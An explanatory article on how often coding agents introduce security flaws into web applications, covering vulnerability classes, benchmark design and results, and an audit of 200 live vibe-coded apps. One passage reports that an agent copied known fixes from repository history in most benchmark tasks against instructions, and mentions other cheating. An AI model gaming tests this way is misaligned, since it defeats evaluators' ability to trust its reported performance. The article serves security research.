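# How far coding agents expose web applications to security vulnerabilities

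## What keeps a web application secure, and what does a coding agent change?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a code base, edit files, run commands and revise its own work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out with little supervision. Building an application this way and accepting the code with little or no review is called "vibe coding". *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 68% used coding agents daily at work.

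*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected 9,041 vibe-coded applications, and over 96% of them were web applications. A web application is a program on a server that answers requests from browsers, often for many customers whose data is stored in one database. Its security depends on small protections in its code, and one missing check can expose every customer's records. The concern with coding agents is whether they write these protections when a task needs them and leave existing ones intact. Attackers can also target the agent itself, for instance by planting instructions in a repository it will read, but that is a separate problem from flaws in the application's code.

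### One request through a billing application

A hypothetical billing service has several thousand companies as customers, and Alice works for one of them. When she clicks on an invoice, her browser sends a request for `/invoices/1042` with a cookie it received when she logged in.

The server first matches the address to a route, which pairs an address pattern with the function that will handle the request (the handler). To be secure at this step, the application must expose only the routes its developers intend, each behind the right checks. If someone adds `/invoices/export` for debugging, outside the group of routes that require a login, and forgets to remove it, anyone who guesses the address can download every invoice in the system.

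The request passes through middleware, code that runs before the handlers for all routes or a group of them. In the billing application, the middleware reads Alice's cookie to work out who she is. Establishing who is making a request, for example by password, session or token, is called authentication. Suppose the cookie contains Alice's user number and a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. If the middleware doesn't verify the signature, Bob, who works for another company, can put Alice's user number in his own cookie, and the application will treat him as Alice.

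Some applications store a whole session object in the cookie instead of just a number. They convert the object to text, send it to the browser, and rebuild it when the cookie comes back. Rebuilding program objects from received data is called deserialization, and it is dangerous when the sender can choose what the program creates. For example, data in Python's pickle format can contain instructions that run during loading, so a server that unpickles a stranger's cookie may run the stranger's commands. A plain data format such as JSON avoids this.

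Once the application has identified Alice, it must still check whether she may see invoice 1042. This check is called authorization, and it determines whether a person may perform a particular action on a particular piece of data. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, warns in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* that users who have proved their identity often still have no right to use much of a system's functionality. In the billing application, only the account that owns an invoice may see it. If the handler doesn't apply this rule, Alice can change 1042 to 1043 in the address bar and read another company's invoice.

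Any failure of authorization counts as broken access control, which OWASP (2025) ranks first in its Top 10, a periodically revised list of the main web application risks. A flaw that lets an attacker reach someone else's data by altering an identifier is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). This old and very simple attack can do serious damage. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, an advisory issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with its Australian counterpart and the National Security Agency, reports that IDOR flaws led to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

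Next, the application copies request fields and database rows into program objects and back, which is called object mapping. Suppose Alice wants to correct the billing address on her company's invoice. Her browser submits a form, and many frameworks can copy every submitted field into the invoice object automatically. Alice can then add a field that the form never contained, `status=paid`, and mark the invoice as paid. This flaw, called mass assignment, lets a user set a field that the developers never meant to expose. In the standard example, from OWASP's *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet*, the extra field is `isAdmin=true`. The guide also describes a 2012 case in which a GitHub user exploited mass assignment to add his own access key to organizations on the site, which let him change their code. The usual defence is an explicit list of the fields that a user may set.

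The handler also has to build the database command that fetches the invoice, a step known as query construction. The safe method is a parameterized query, which passes the command and the invoice number to the database separately, so the database treats the number only as a value. The unsafe method pastes the user's input into the text of the command. If the input is `1042 OR 1=1`, the condition is true for every row and the database returns every invoice. This flaw, called injection, causes untrusted input to execute as part of a query, a command or a web page.

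Injection into a web page happens at the last step, when the application turns the invoice into HTML. Escaping protects against it by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML so that the browser displays them as text. Without escaping, someone who can type a script into an invoice's memo field can make it run in the browser of whoever opens the invoice. This is called cross-site scripting. OWASP puts it in the same category as SQL injection, but describes cross-site scripting as frequent and low in impact, and SQL injection as rarer and high in impact.

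### Local and application-wide protections

Here is the query from the billing application in its safe, parameterized form:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [invoice_id])
```

A reviewer can see from this line alone that the invoice number cannot alter the command. The line would be just as safe from injection in any other application. This kind of protection is local, because the evidence for it is all in one place.

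A reader cannot tell whether the same line contains an authorization flaw by looking at that line alone. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting broken access control, uses the example of a very similar invoice route that requires a login and then fetches an invoice by its number alone. This is a serious hole if invoices belong to accounts, but correct if all users share them. It is also harmless if earlier code has already confirmed that the invoice belongs to the caller. Saying that a check is missing is therefore, as the paper puts it, a claim about the whole application, and a reader has to know both the intended policy and everything that runs before the line to judge it.

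Ownership is an application-wide protection in a second sense, because every route that touches an invoice has to enforce it, including the ones that email it, delete it, export it or return it in search results. The 25 open-source applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes, and the largest had 999. If every route in a median-sized application needs the check, developers who remember it 99% of the time still leave about two routes open, either of which an attacker could exploit.

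Several protections fall in between. Middleware that verifies a login is a single piece of code, but it protects only the routes that pass through it. A list of permitted fields is defined next to one object, but whoever writes it has to know that customers must not change the `status` field.

OWASP recommends configuring permission checks globally instead of handler by handler, and denying access by default, so that a route with no rule refuses everyone. This works well for a requirement such as "the user has logged in". It is a less complete solution for checking whether a user owns the data, since CISA notes that each use case is unique and that no simple library or security function can fix the problem. A check can also compare the wrong user, record or role. Central enforcement can ensure that some check always runs, but somebody still has to work out the right check for each kind of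 data.

### What an agent does in one task

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and standing instructions and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message instead. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together.

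Suppose a developer at the billing company types "let customers download an invoice as a PDF". The agent searches the repository for "invoice" and opens the file with the existing routes, the definition of the invoice object and a file of tests. It probably leaves most of the repository unread. Real code bases are large, and those in the benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) average 236,000 lines across almost 1,200 files. Everything the agent reads also fills its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, and Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that performance degrades as the window fills. So the agent adds a route modelled on the existing ones, including their login check, and runs the tests. One fails because of a date format, so the agent fixes the format and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent reports that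 the feature is ready.

Coding agents often stop when the tests pass, but they don't have to. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude ordinarily ends its turn when it judges the task complete. If it has a check that returns pass or fail, it can keep revising until the check passes. Developers can require this with a script that blocks the turn from ending, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. The choice of check matters a great deal because it defines what "finished" means. If no test tries to open another user's invoice, the test suite won't show the agent that the code fails to verify who owns it.

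Ordinary functional tests very likely have that gap. A natural test for the PDF feature creates an invoice for Alice's company, logs in as Alice, requests the file and confirms that it shows the right total. This test passes whether or not the route checks ownership, because Alice owns the invoice. To catch a missing check, a test has to log in as Bob, request Alice's invoice and expect a refusal. Most functional tests confirm that people can do what they are supposed to do, and the feature request did not mention a permission check to stop them from doing anything else.

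Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, around this gap. It contains 186 features from open-source Python projects that human programmers first wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. The researchers included a feature only if its vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. Each task has an average of 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests, so code can pass dozens of functional tests and still contain a real vulnerability. The benchmark cannot show how often this happens in general, because the researchers selected for it. Its tasks also cover 79 types of weakness, many of which have nothing to do with permissions.

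It also shows that people made all of these mistakes before any agent did. An agent changes who holds the relevant knowledge. A developer at the billing company knows that invoices belong to accounts before opening any files, but an agent has to infer this from the part of the code it reads or from any instructions someone wrote down. A developer who reviews the change has a second chance to notice the omission, but vibe coding largely removes that chance.

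### How researchers find and count flaws

Static analysis examines source code without running it. A static analyzer can follow a user's input from the request to the database command and report any place where the code inserts it unsafely. Static analysis suits local protections because their rules are the same in every application. Dynamic testing sends requests to a running application and looks for misbehaviour. To find a missing ownership check, a tester can send the same request from two accounts and compare the responses. However, CISA cautions that not all dynamic tools can detect such flaws and that some need special configuration and custom rules.

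An exploit test runs an automated attack on an application and counts the code as vulnerable if the attack succeeds. Sun and colleagues use two kinds in their experiments on web backends. Black-box exploits work through the application's public interface. One tries to read a marker file that the researchers planted outside the permitted directory, and succeeds if the application returns the file's contents. White-box exploits inspect what the application leaves behind, for example to check whether it stored passwords in plain text. In a manual audit, a person reads the code or probes the application and decides what counts as a flaw. An auditor can find out the application's intended rules, but the work is slow.

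These methods produce numbers that look alike but measure different things. A scanner finding is a suspected weakness. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness, covers weaknesses that "can become vulnerabilities", according to MITRE's page *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*. Whether a weakness becomes a vulnerability depends on whether an attacker can reach it and gain something from it. The number of findings can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. When Duarte and colleagues ran the static analyzer Semgrep on code containing 30 known access-control flaws, it produced 6,398 findings, none of which identified any of the 30. Some may have pointed to real flaws of other kinds, which the benchmark did not score.

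Code fails an exploit test when the attack works, which is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a scanner finding. When the attack does not work, the application may be safe, or it may be open to an attack that nobody wrote. One flaw can also hide another. Sun and colleagues describe an application that both protected credentials badly and lacked an authorization check. The missing check already exposed the data, so the test for badly protected credentials did not trigger. *SecureVibeBench* (2025), another benchmark for coding agents, also runs Semgrep to look for new flaws that its exploits do not target.

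A confirmed vulnerability is one that somebody has checked against both the running application and its intended rules. A working demonstration of an attack isn't always enough to confirm one. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), AI agents searched about 25 web applications and reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration that the agents had run themselves. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that some of the attacks worked only in a test environment. One agent reported that a user could reach another user's data, but the application's rules gave both users access to it. Whether access to a record is a flaw depends on the application's policy, unlike an attack that makes a server run a stranger's commands, which is always a flaw.

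Vulnerability totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. Suppose 12 routes in the billing application each contain the same unsafe query. A scanner reports 12 findings, an exploit test that attacks one of the routes records one failure, and an auditor may well write a single entry saying that the invoice queries are open to injection. OWASP notes that automated tools list every instance of a flaw, while manual testers tend to list a repeated flaw once. For its Top 10, it instead counts the applications with at least one instance. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* audited live applications by removing duplicate reports, using an AI agent to discard those with clearly invalid attack paths, and passing the rest to human reviewers. The resulting total is not comparable with raw scanner output.

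Controlled experiments on coding agents often report a secure-and-correct rate, the share of attempts that pass both the functional tests and the security tests. Suppose an agent attempts the PDF feature 100 times. The feature works in 60 attempts, and in 15 of those it also withstands every attack, so the secure-and-correct rate is 15%. The same results could be reported as 25% of the working versions being secure, or 75% being vulnerable. Suppose also that 35 of the 40 broken attempts resist every attack, perhaps because the route returns an error to everybody. Counting every attempt that resists attack would then give a security rate of 50%, mostly from code that doesn't work. The secure-and-correct rate excludes those broken attempts. In the 2025 experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the best-performing agent produced working code in 57% of tasks and code that was both working and secure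 in 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

In Sun and colleagues' definition of the rate, each attempt scores 1 or 0 for function and for each type of vulnerability the tests cover. An attempt's scores are multiplied together, which gives 1 only if every score is 1, and the rate is the average of these products over all tasks and attempts. Adding another attack to the tests can therefore lower the rate but never raise it. A PDF route with no ownership check would score 1 in a benchmark that never logs in as Bob. A measured rate is thus an upper limit on the share of code that is secure, and rates from two benchmarks are comparable only if their tasks and attacks are similar.

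## How often do coding agents write vulnerable code in controlled tests?

In controlled tests published in 2025 and 2026, from a quarter to more than four-fifths of the working code that AI models and agents wrote had a security flaw. Newer models do better than older ones on the same tests, but the kind of test affects the rate at least as much as the model does. The task may be a single function, a small back end, a complete application or a new feature in a large existing project, and the tests don't all check for the same flaws.

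### Adding a feature to an existing project

SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to the everyday use of an agent on an established code base. The researchers narrowed more than 20,000 commits that had fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects over the previous ten years down to 186. For each one, they took the version just before the fix and had an AI agent delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request for the feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the security risk. The agent under test then has to write the feature again. The reference solutions average 175 lines of code. The agent can explore the repository and run code, but it never sees the security tests, most of which the original programmers added along with the fix.

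In one task, from the widely used Python web framework Django, the agent has to write the function that checks a password against the stored version. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure function runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the open-source harness SWE-agent, wrote a version that returns immediately for these accounts. Its result is correct and the functional tests pass, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist. The benchmark counts this flaw the same as one that exposes every invoice in a billing application, which is much more serious.

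Zhao and colleagues combined three harnesses with four models and gave each combination one attempt per task. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code most often, but 11.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro reached 12.9%, although only 37.1% of its solutions worked. The lowest rate of correct and secure solutions was 3.8%. All runs included a short general reminder to consider security.

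An agent that solves only the easy tasks may look more secure than it is, so the researchers also compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. On this common set, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's, even though Claude solved far more tasks overall. Among these models, better programming ability was not associated with safer code.

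These models are now several generations old. Newer scores come mainly from the Agent Security League, a public leaderboard that the security company Endor Labs runs on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells security products and benefits from alarming numbers, but it first repeated four of the academic experiments, which helps to check for bias. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports secure-and-correct rates slightly below the originals in two cases and slightly above in the other two. The largest gap was for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 7.5% instead of 10.5%. These differences are weak evidence of bias, but they give a good indication of how much a score can change when someone repeats the test.

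Endor Labs also found that agents cheated. Each task comes with the project's full version history, which contains the original fix. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used this history in 163 of 200 tasks, although it was told not to. Endor Labs now inspects each agent's actions and excludes copied solutions from the League's scores. It later found other kinds of cheating and some scoring errors, which had inflated several results.

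The table shows how scores on these tasks have changed. The first row is from Zhao and colleagues, and the other rows are from the League. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Agent | Scores published | Working | Working and secure | Working code that was vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 study | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
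| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The best scores for writing code that is both secure and correct have risen since April 2026, when Compagna concluded that agents were getting much better at writing code that works but not at writing code that is safe. Two days after that conclusion, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first secure-and-correct score above 20%. By June the best score on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In September *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, about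 three times the best result in the original study.

Agents have improved, but the three in the September comparison (Compagna, 2026) are closer than their ranking suggests. Claude Fable 5.1 leads because more of its solutions work. Among working solutions, all three agents left the known flaw in slightly more than half. Fable 5.1's secure-and-correct rate of 36.9% has a margin of error of roughly seven points in either direction, because the test has only around 200 tasks. Endor Labs has also revised its figures more than once. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported a secure-and-correct rate of 23.5% for that agent in July, but the September comparison lists it at 20.1%.

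The harness a model runs in also affects results, but it changes how often the code works more than how often it is secure. When Endor Labs first tested GPT-5.5, the model produced working code in 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex. The code was both correct and secure in 23.5% of tasks in Cursor and 20.1% in Codex.

In a separate study from July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 coding tasks to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026). He also drew on SusVibes, along with CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets. The models' answers worked in 83% to 95% of cases, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. So between two-thirds and three-quarters of the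 working answers contained that flaw. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

The low end of Kabanov's range equals the League's best score at the time. Differences in harness, instructions and the treatment of copied solutions could easily explain why the rest of the range is higher. Both sets of results show that by mid-2026 the best systems solved most of these tasks but left the known flaw in most of their solutions. Kabanov also found cases in which a model described the correct defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it, so missing knowledge of the defence doesn't explain all of the failures.

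### Building a back end from a specification

In a second line of tests, the model starts with an empty project. In Vero and colleagues' *BaxBench* (2025), each task is to write the complete back end of a small web application from a description and a formal list of its endpoints, the addresses that accept requests. The benchmark pairs each of 28 applications with each of 14 web frameworks, for 392 tasks. The test system runs each program in isolation, sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attacks it with exploits that security experts prepared for that application. The exploits use only the endpoints and a few things that can be observed from outside the program, such as the contents of the database, so the same attack can be tried on a program in any language.

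In 2025, Vero and colleagues had 11 models write programs and could exploit around half of the ones that worked. The models lacked the tools that let an agent run its code and revise it, so the test doesn't measure agents directly.

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful over time because its tasks end up in the training data of later models and become too easy for better models. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) therefore automates the writing of new tasks. GPT-5 invents an application, writes functional tests for it, looks for likely vulnerabilities and writes an exploit for each. The main risk is that an exploit reports a flaw that doesn't exist or misses one that does. To check for this, the system makes a second version of a sample program by either repairing or introducing the vulnerability. It keeps the exploit only if the attack succeeds against the vulnerable version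 and fails against the secure one. A new task costs less than $4 and takes about 15 minutes of human checking, compared with three hours to build one by hand.

The researchers first tried the system on the original BaxBench applications. Its exploits matched or outperformed the experts' exploits, so BaxBench had probably counted some vulnerable programs as secure, and "around half" is more likely too low than too high. They then built AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications at three levels of difficulty. The easiest have a single endpoint, the middle group is slightly harder than BaxBench, and the hardest were difficult even for the best of the 14 models tested. The models performed in much the same pattern as on BaxBench, which suggests that the older results did not depend on its particular choice of applications.

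More recent results suggest substantial progress on the original tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) used one version of each of the 28 BaxBench applications and included runs with no security advice. When a model wrote the program in a direct call, 17 of 26 working programs resisted every exploit. When an agent wrote it, 16 of 23 did in one Python framework and 18 of 24 in another. Attackers could therefore exploit 25% to 35% of the working programs, down from around half in 2025.

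These samples are so small that each program changes the result by about four percentage points, so the agent's slight advantage over the direct call could easily be chance. BaxBench had also been public for 20 months by then, so the model's training data may have included its tasks. AutoBaxBench is newer and better suited to current models. Sun and colleagues adapted 96 of its tasks for agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, mainly to study how the surrounding code affects what an agent writes. They say newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities than older ones, but still a significant number.

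### Completing a single function

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has run the same small test on more than 150 models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test's 80 tasks. In each task, a model completes one function from a comment that says what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analyzer on the result. The tasks cover four programming languages and four flaws: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which unfiltered input lets an attacker forge entries in a log file. Each combination of language and flaw has five tasks.

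In October 2026 Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since its testing began. The average pass rate had risen to 62%, from 56% in the summer edition, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The best score had risen from 68% to 73%, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol.

Jeroen Vonk, a blogger who builds his own site with Claude Code, questions the October gain in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026). He points out that Veracode tested 11 models in the summer and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from adding stronger models. Almost all of the improvement was in cross-site scripting, where the pass rate rose from 15% to 18%. Pass rates barely changed for the other three types of flaw, at 87.4% for weak cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection and only 12.6% for log injection.

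Vonk also noticed that the four pass rates average 50.4%, below the headline figure of 62%, and suggested that some flaws may have more tasks than others. But the design that Veracode described in the spring has 20 tasks for each flaw, so the two figures should be equal. The spring results have a similar gap, since the four flaws average 49% and the headline figure is 55%. The headline and the breakdown probably cover different sets of results.

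By Veracode's figures, the record score is only one point above the best score from a year earlier. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on the same 80-task benchmark. The large and stable difference between types of flaw is a more reliable finding than the recent rise in the average. Models usually write safe database queries but usually fail to clean text before it goes into a page or a log.

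### Building a complete application

The security company Tenzai had five coding agents build three applications each and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, an average of 4.6 per application. Authorization flaws were frequent, but none of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw.

Tenzai's result and Veracode's can both be right, even though models failed 82% of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks. Many modern web frameworks escape text automatically when they build a page, so an agent that builds a whole application with one of them may never write the risky code that inserts text into the page. A Veracode task can ask for just that code. Veracode also counts scanner findings, while Tenzai counts flaws that an attacker could exploit.

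Fifteen applications are too few to show that agents no longer introduce injection flaws. If 18% of such applications had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, a sample of 15 would still include no flawed applications about one time in 20. The pattern is more informative than the exact counts. Veracode's test does not cover authorization, so a model could score 100% on it and still write an application that lets any customer read every other customer's invoices.

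### Why the rates differ

The rates differ partly because the tasks require different amounts of code. Suppose an agent makes the right choice 95% of the time whenever security is at stake. A function with one such choice will be secure in 95% of attempts, but a back end with ten independent choices will be secure in only about 60%, because a single mistake makes it insecure. This may partly explain why AutoBaxBench applications with more endpoints are harder to get right.

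The benchmarks also test for different flaws. Each SusVibes task has a few security tests, which target the flaw that the original programmers introduced. If an agent avoids that flaw but creates another, the benchmark will usually count its code as secure. BaxBench attacks each application in several ways, so it has more chances to find a flaw, but its applications are small and precisely specified. An agent that writes one from scratch doesn't have to find an ownership rule in a large code base. SusVibes tasks require this kind of search, but they come from many kinds of Python projects, including data science and developer tools, so the scores are not specific to web applications.

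The most important difference is how the researchers chose the tasks. Vero and colleagues chose applications that expose a back end to several common attacks, and Veracode wrote functions that have both a safe and an unsafe solution. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues used only features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely. These features are likely to be unusually hard to implement securely, since whatever misled the programmer may well mislead an agent too. Most of what developers ask for is not like this, so when more than half of an agent's working solutions to SusVibes tasks are vulnerable, that does not mean more than half of its everyday changes are.

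### Do people do better?

SusVibes cannot show whether coding agents write more secure code than people, because its selection method fixes the human scores in advance. The original programmers' first versions score 0% by design, and their repaired versions score 100%. Even the weakest agent of 2025 scores higher than the first versions, and even the strongest agent of 2026 scores far lower than the repaired ones.

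A benchmark built only from features that programmers got wrong can't show whether an agent writes safer code than they do, because it leaves out the features they got right. Suppose that programmers write 1,000 features with some security risk and introduce a vulnerability in 50 of them, a failure rate of 5%. Researchers build a benchmark from those 50, and an agent fails on 30, a failure rate of 60%. If the agent would have written the other 950 features securely, its failure rate across all 1,000 would be 3%, lower than the programmers' rate. If it would have failed on a tenth of the other 950, the same benchmark result would go with an overall rate of 12.5%, more than twice the programmers' rate.

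A fair comparison would give programmers and agents the same feature requests in the same repositories, with the same hidden tests. Its designers would also have to decide how much time and experience the programmers should have, and whether a colleague may review their work before it is scored. None of the benchmarks above reports scores for programmers tested this way. The BaxBench and Veracode tasks would suit this comparison better than those in SusVibes, which were selected because human programmers had failed at them.

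The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026), an anonymous and rather one-sided article, describes a 2023 Stanford study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than developers without one, and were more confident that it was secure. This is a reason to worry about how carefully people check an AI system's work. But it doesn't show whether a 2026 agent working alone writes safer code than a typical developer, because everyone in the study was a human developer, with or without help, and the assistants of 2023 were much weaker than current agents.

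Researchers don't know the rate of vulnerabilities in ordinary work and have to estimate it separately, by examining software that people built for their own purposes. One audit did this with 200 live vibe-coded applications.

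## Which components fail most often in applications already online?

Access control failed most often in the most detailed audit of live applications built by coding agents. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities in the 200 applications audited. Broken access control made up 29% of the vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. An access-control flaw in one healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information. The platform also had a command injection flaw that let an attacker take full control of its back end.

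### How the audit worked

GitHub doesn't label vibe-coded applications, so Deng and colleagues searched it for traces left by two popular tools. Claude Code leaves a `.claude` directory in the repository, and Lovable, a platform that builds applications from a description, puts its name in the page's metadata. The search returned 74,800 repositories. The researchers dropped very small and very large repositories, those with almost no documentation, and tutorials and examples, which left 38,078.

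These traces show only that someone used the tool in the project. To find applications that an agent had written almost entirely, the researchers looked at the signatures that agents add to their commits (saved sets of changes), such as a line naming Claude as a co-author. They kept a repository only if an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, with a median of about 8,250 lines of code and just over eight days between the first and last commit. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers picked 200 of the 984 at random.

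Two AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex, did the first round of auditing. Each audited every application twice, once with security instructions published by OpenAI and once with a community collection that also runs conventional scanners. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports of flaws. Many were duplicates, because the four audits of an application often described the same flaw differently. The researchers merged the duplicates with help from AI agents and checked each project's history to confirm that a coding agent had introduced the flaw, which left 2,125 candidates.

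A validation agent then traced whether a user's input could reach the vulnerable code, looked for checks along the way and tried a harmless attack on the live site. This narrowed the list to 1,287. Two authors then independently read the code behind each remaining candidate and examined the live site. They counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186. In total, validation rejected about 44% of the distinct flaws that the auditing agents reported, and the validation agent accounted for most of those rejections.

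To check for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 repositories without seeing the process's results, and everything they found was already on its list. With no misses in 20 repositories, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that a human auditor would find something new in fewer than about 15% of applications. This bound does not apply to the share of individual flaws missed. The process also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an application made deliberately insecure for teaching. This is weaker evidence because Juice Shop's flaws are widely documented and the models had probably seen many of them in training, although some became public only after that training.

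### What failed and where

The table groups the flaws by OWASP category. An application counts as affected if it has at least one flaw in that category. The last column divides the flaws among back-end code (which runs on the server), front-end code (which runs in the browser), and configuration files.

| Category | Flaws | Applications affected | Critical or high severity | Back end / front end / configuration |
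|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% | 79% | 261 / 77 / 1 |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% | 74% | 102 / 95 / 2 |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% | 71% | 85 / 79 / 12 |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% | 79% | 33 / 46 / 33 |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% | 56% | 69 / 19 / 20 |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 28.0% | 62% | 4 / 6 / 63 |
| Logging failures | 64 | 28.5% | 16% | 21 / 41 / 2 |
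| Insecure design | 62 | 25.0% | 39% | 27 / 35 / 0 |
| Mishandled exceptions | 41 | 16.0% | 20% | 19 / 22 / 0 |
| Data integrity failures | 12 | 6.0% | 33% | 4 / 6 / 2 |

Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, and half of those had six or more. Two-thirds of all the flaws were of critical or high severity.

Back-end code contains 77% of the access-control flaws. An application has to enforce permissions on the server, because users control their own browsers and can send requests without using the page. If the billing application hides the "delete invoice" button from ordinary users but its server accepts the request from anyone, those users can still delete invoices. Injection flaws are split almost evenly between server and browser, since the category covers both database queries and web pages.

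Supply chain failures are mostly in configuration. In this audit they included passwords and keys committed to a public repository, where an attacker can read them. Data integrity failures, which include unsafe deserialization, come last with 12 flaws.

Counting only critical flaws changes the order. Access control still has the most, with 71, but cryptographic failures rise from fourth to second with 52, ahead of authentication with 47 and injection with 32. Almost half of cryptographic failures were critical, compared with about a fifth of access-control flaws. More than half of the critical cryptographic failures were in configuration files, so a review that covered only the application's code would miss them.

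At the other end, only 16% of logging failures were of critical or high severity. It is hard to see how an attacker could exploit a missing log entry by itself, so the test of exploitability was probably looser for this category than for injection. Leaving out logging failures and mishandled exceptions would lower the total by 105 without changing the top of the table.

Larger applications had more flaws, but fewer per line of code. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws each, or 0.85 per thousand lines, while those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4, or 0.22 per thousand. Agents may write larger applications more carefully, or the auditing agents may miss more in a large code base. Merging similar reports may also have turned one mistake repeated across many files into a single entry. These two groups are also small, with only 15 and 24 applications respectively.

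### How far the ranking applies

The sample is 200, so the shares at the top of the table have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Another sample could easily reverse the order of injection and authentication failures. Access control's first place is more certain, because it leads clearly in both the number of flaws and the number of applications affected.

The audit has no matched sample of applications written by people, so it can't show whether agents make these mistakes more often. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's general figures next to their own but warn against comparing the two directly, since the datasets cover different software and use different methods to find flaws. Broken access control appears in 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data and 64% in theirs, but four AI audits of the full source code, followed by tests on the live site, will find much more than a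 routine scan. Access control also comes first in OWASP's own Top 10, so its first place here may reflect web applications in general more than agents.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared bugs in general between agents and people, using merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a project has accepted. Pull requests from people were slightly more likely than those from agents to contain a change that later caused a bug. However, most bugs have nothing to do with security. The study also covered only changes that a project had accepted, whereas many vibe-coded applications go online with little or no review.

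The audited applications are also all open source, and most use JavaScript or TypeScript with the React framework. Deng and colleagues note that many people who build applications with coding agents have little programming experience. A professional team using the same agent on a private billing system would probably produce a different mix of flaws, and an application in Java or Python might too. The results do hold across the two tools in the study. The Claude Code and Lovable projects had similarly high shares of vulnerable applications, and their category rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order.

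Using Claude Code to audit applications it had written may also bias the results, because a model that makes a mistake when writing code may miss it when reviewing that code. The second auditor, from another company, and the human checks reduce this problem.

### Other scans of live applications

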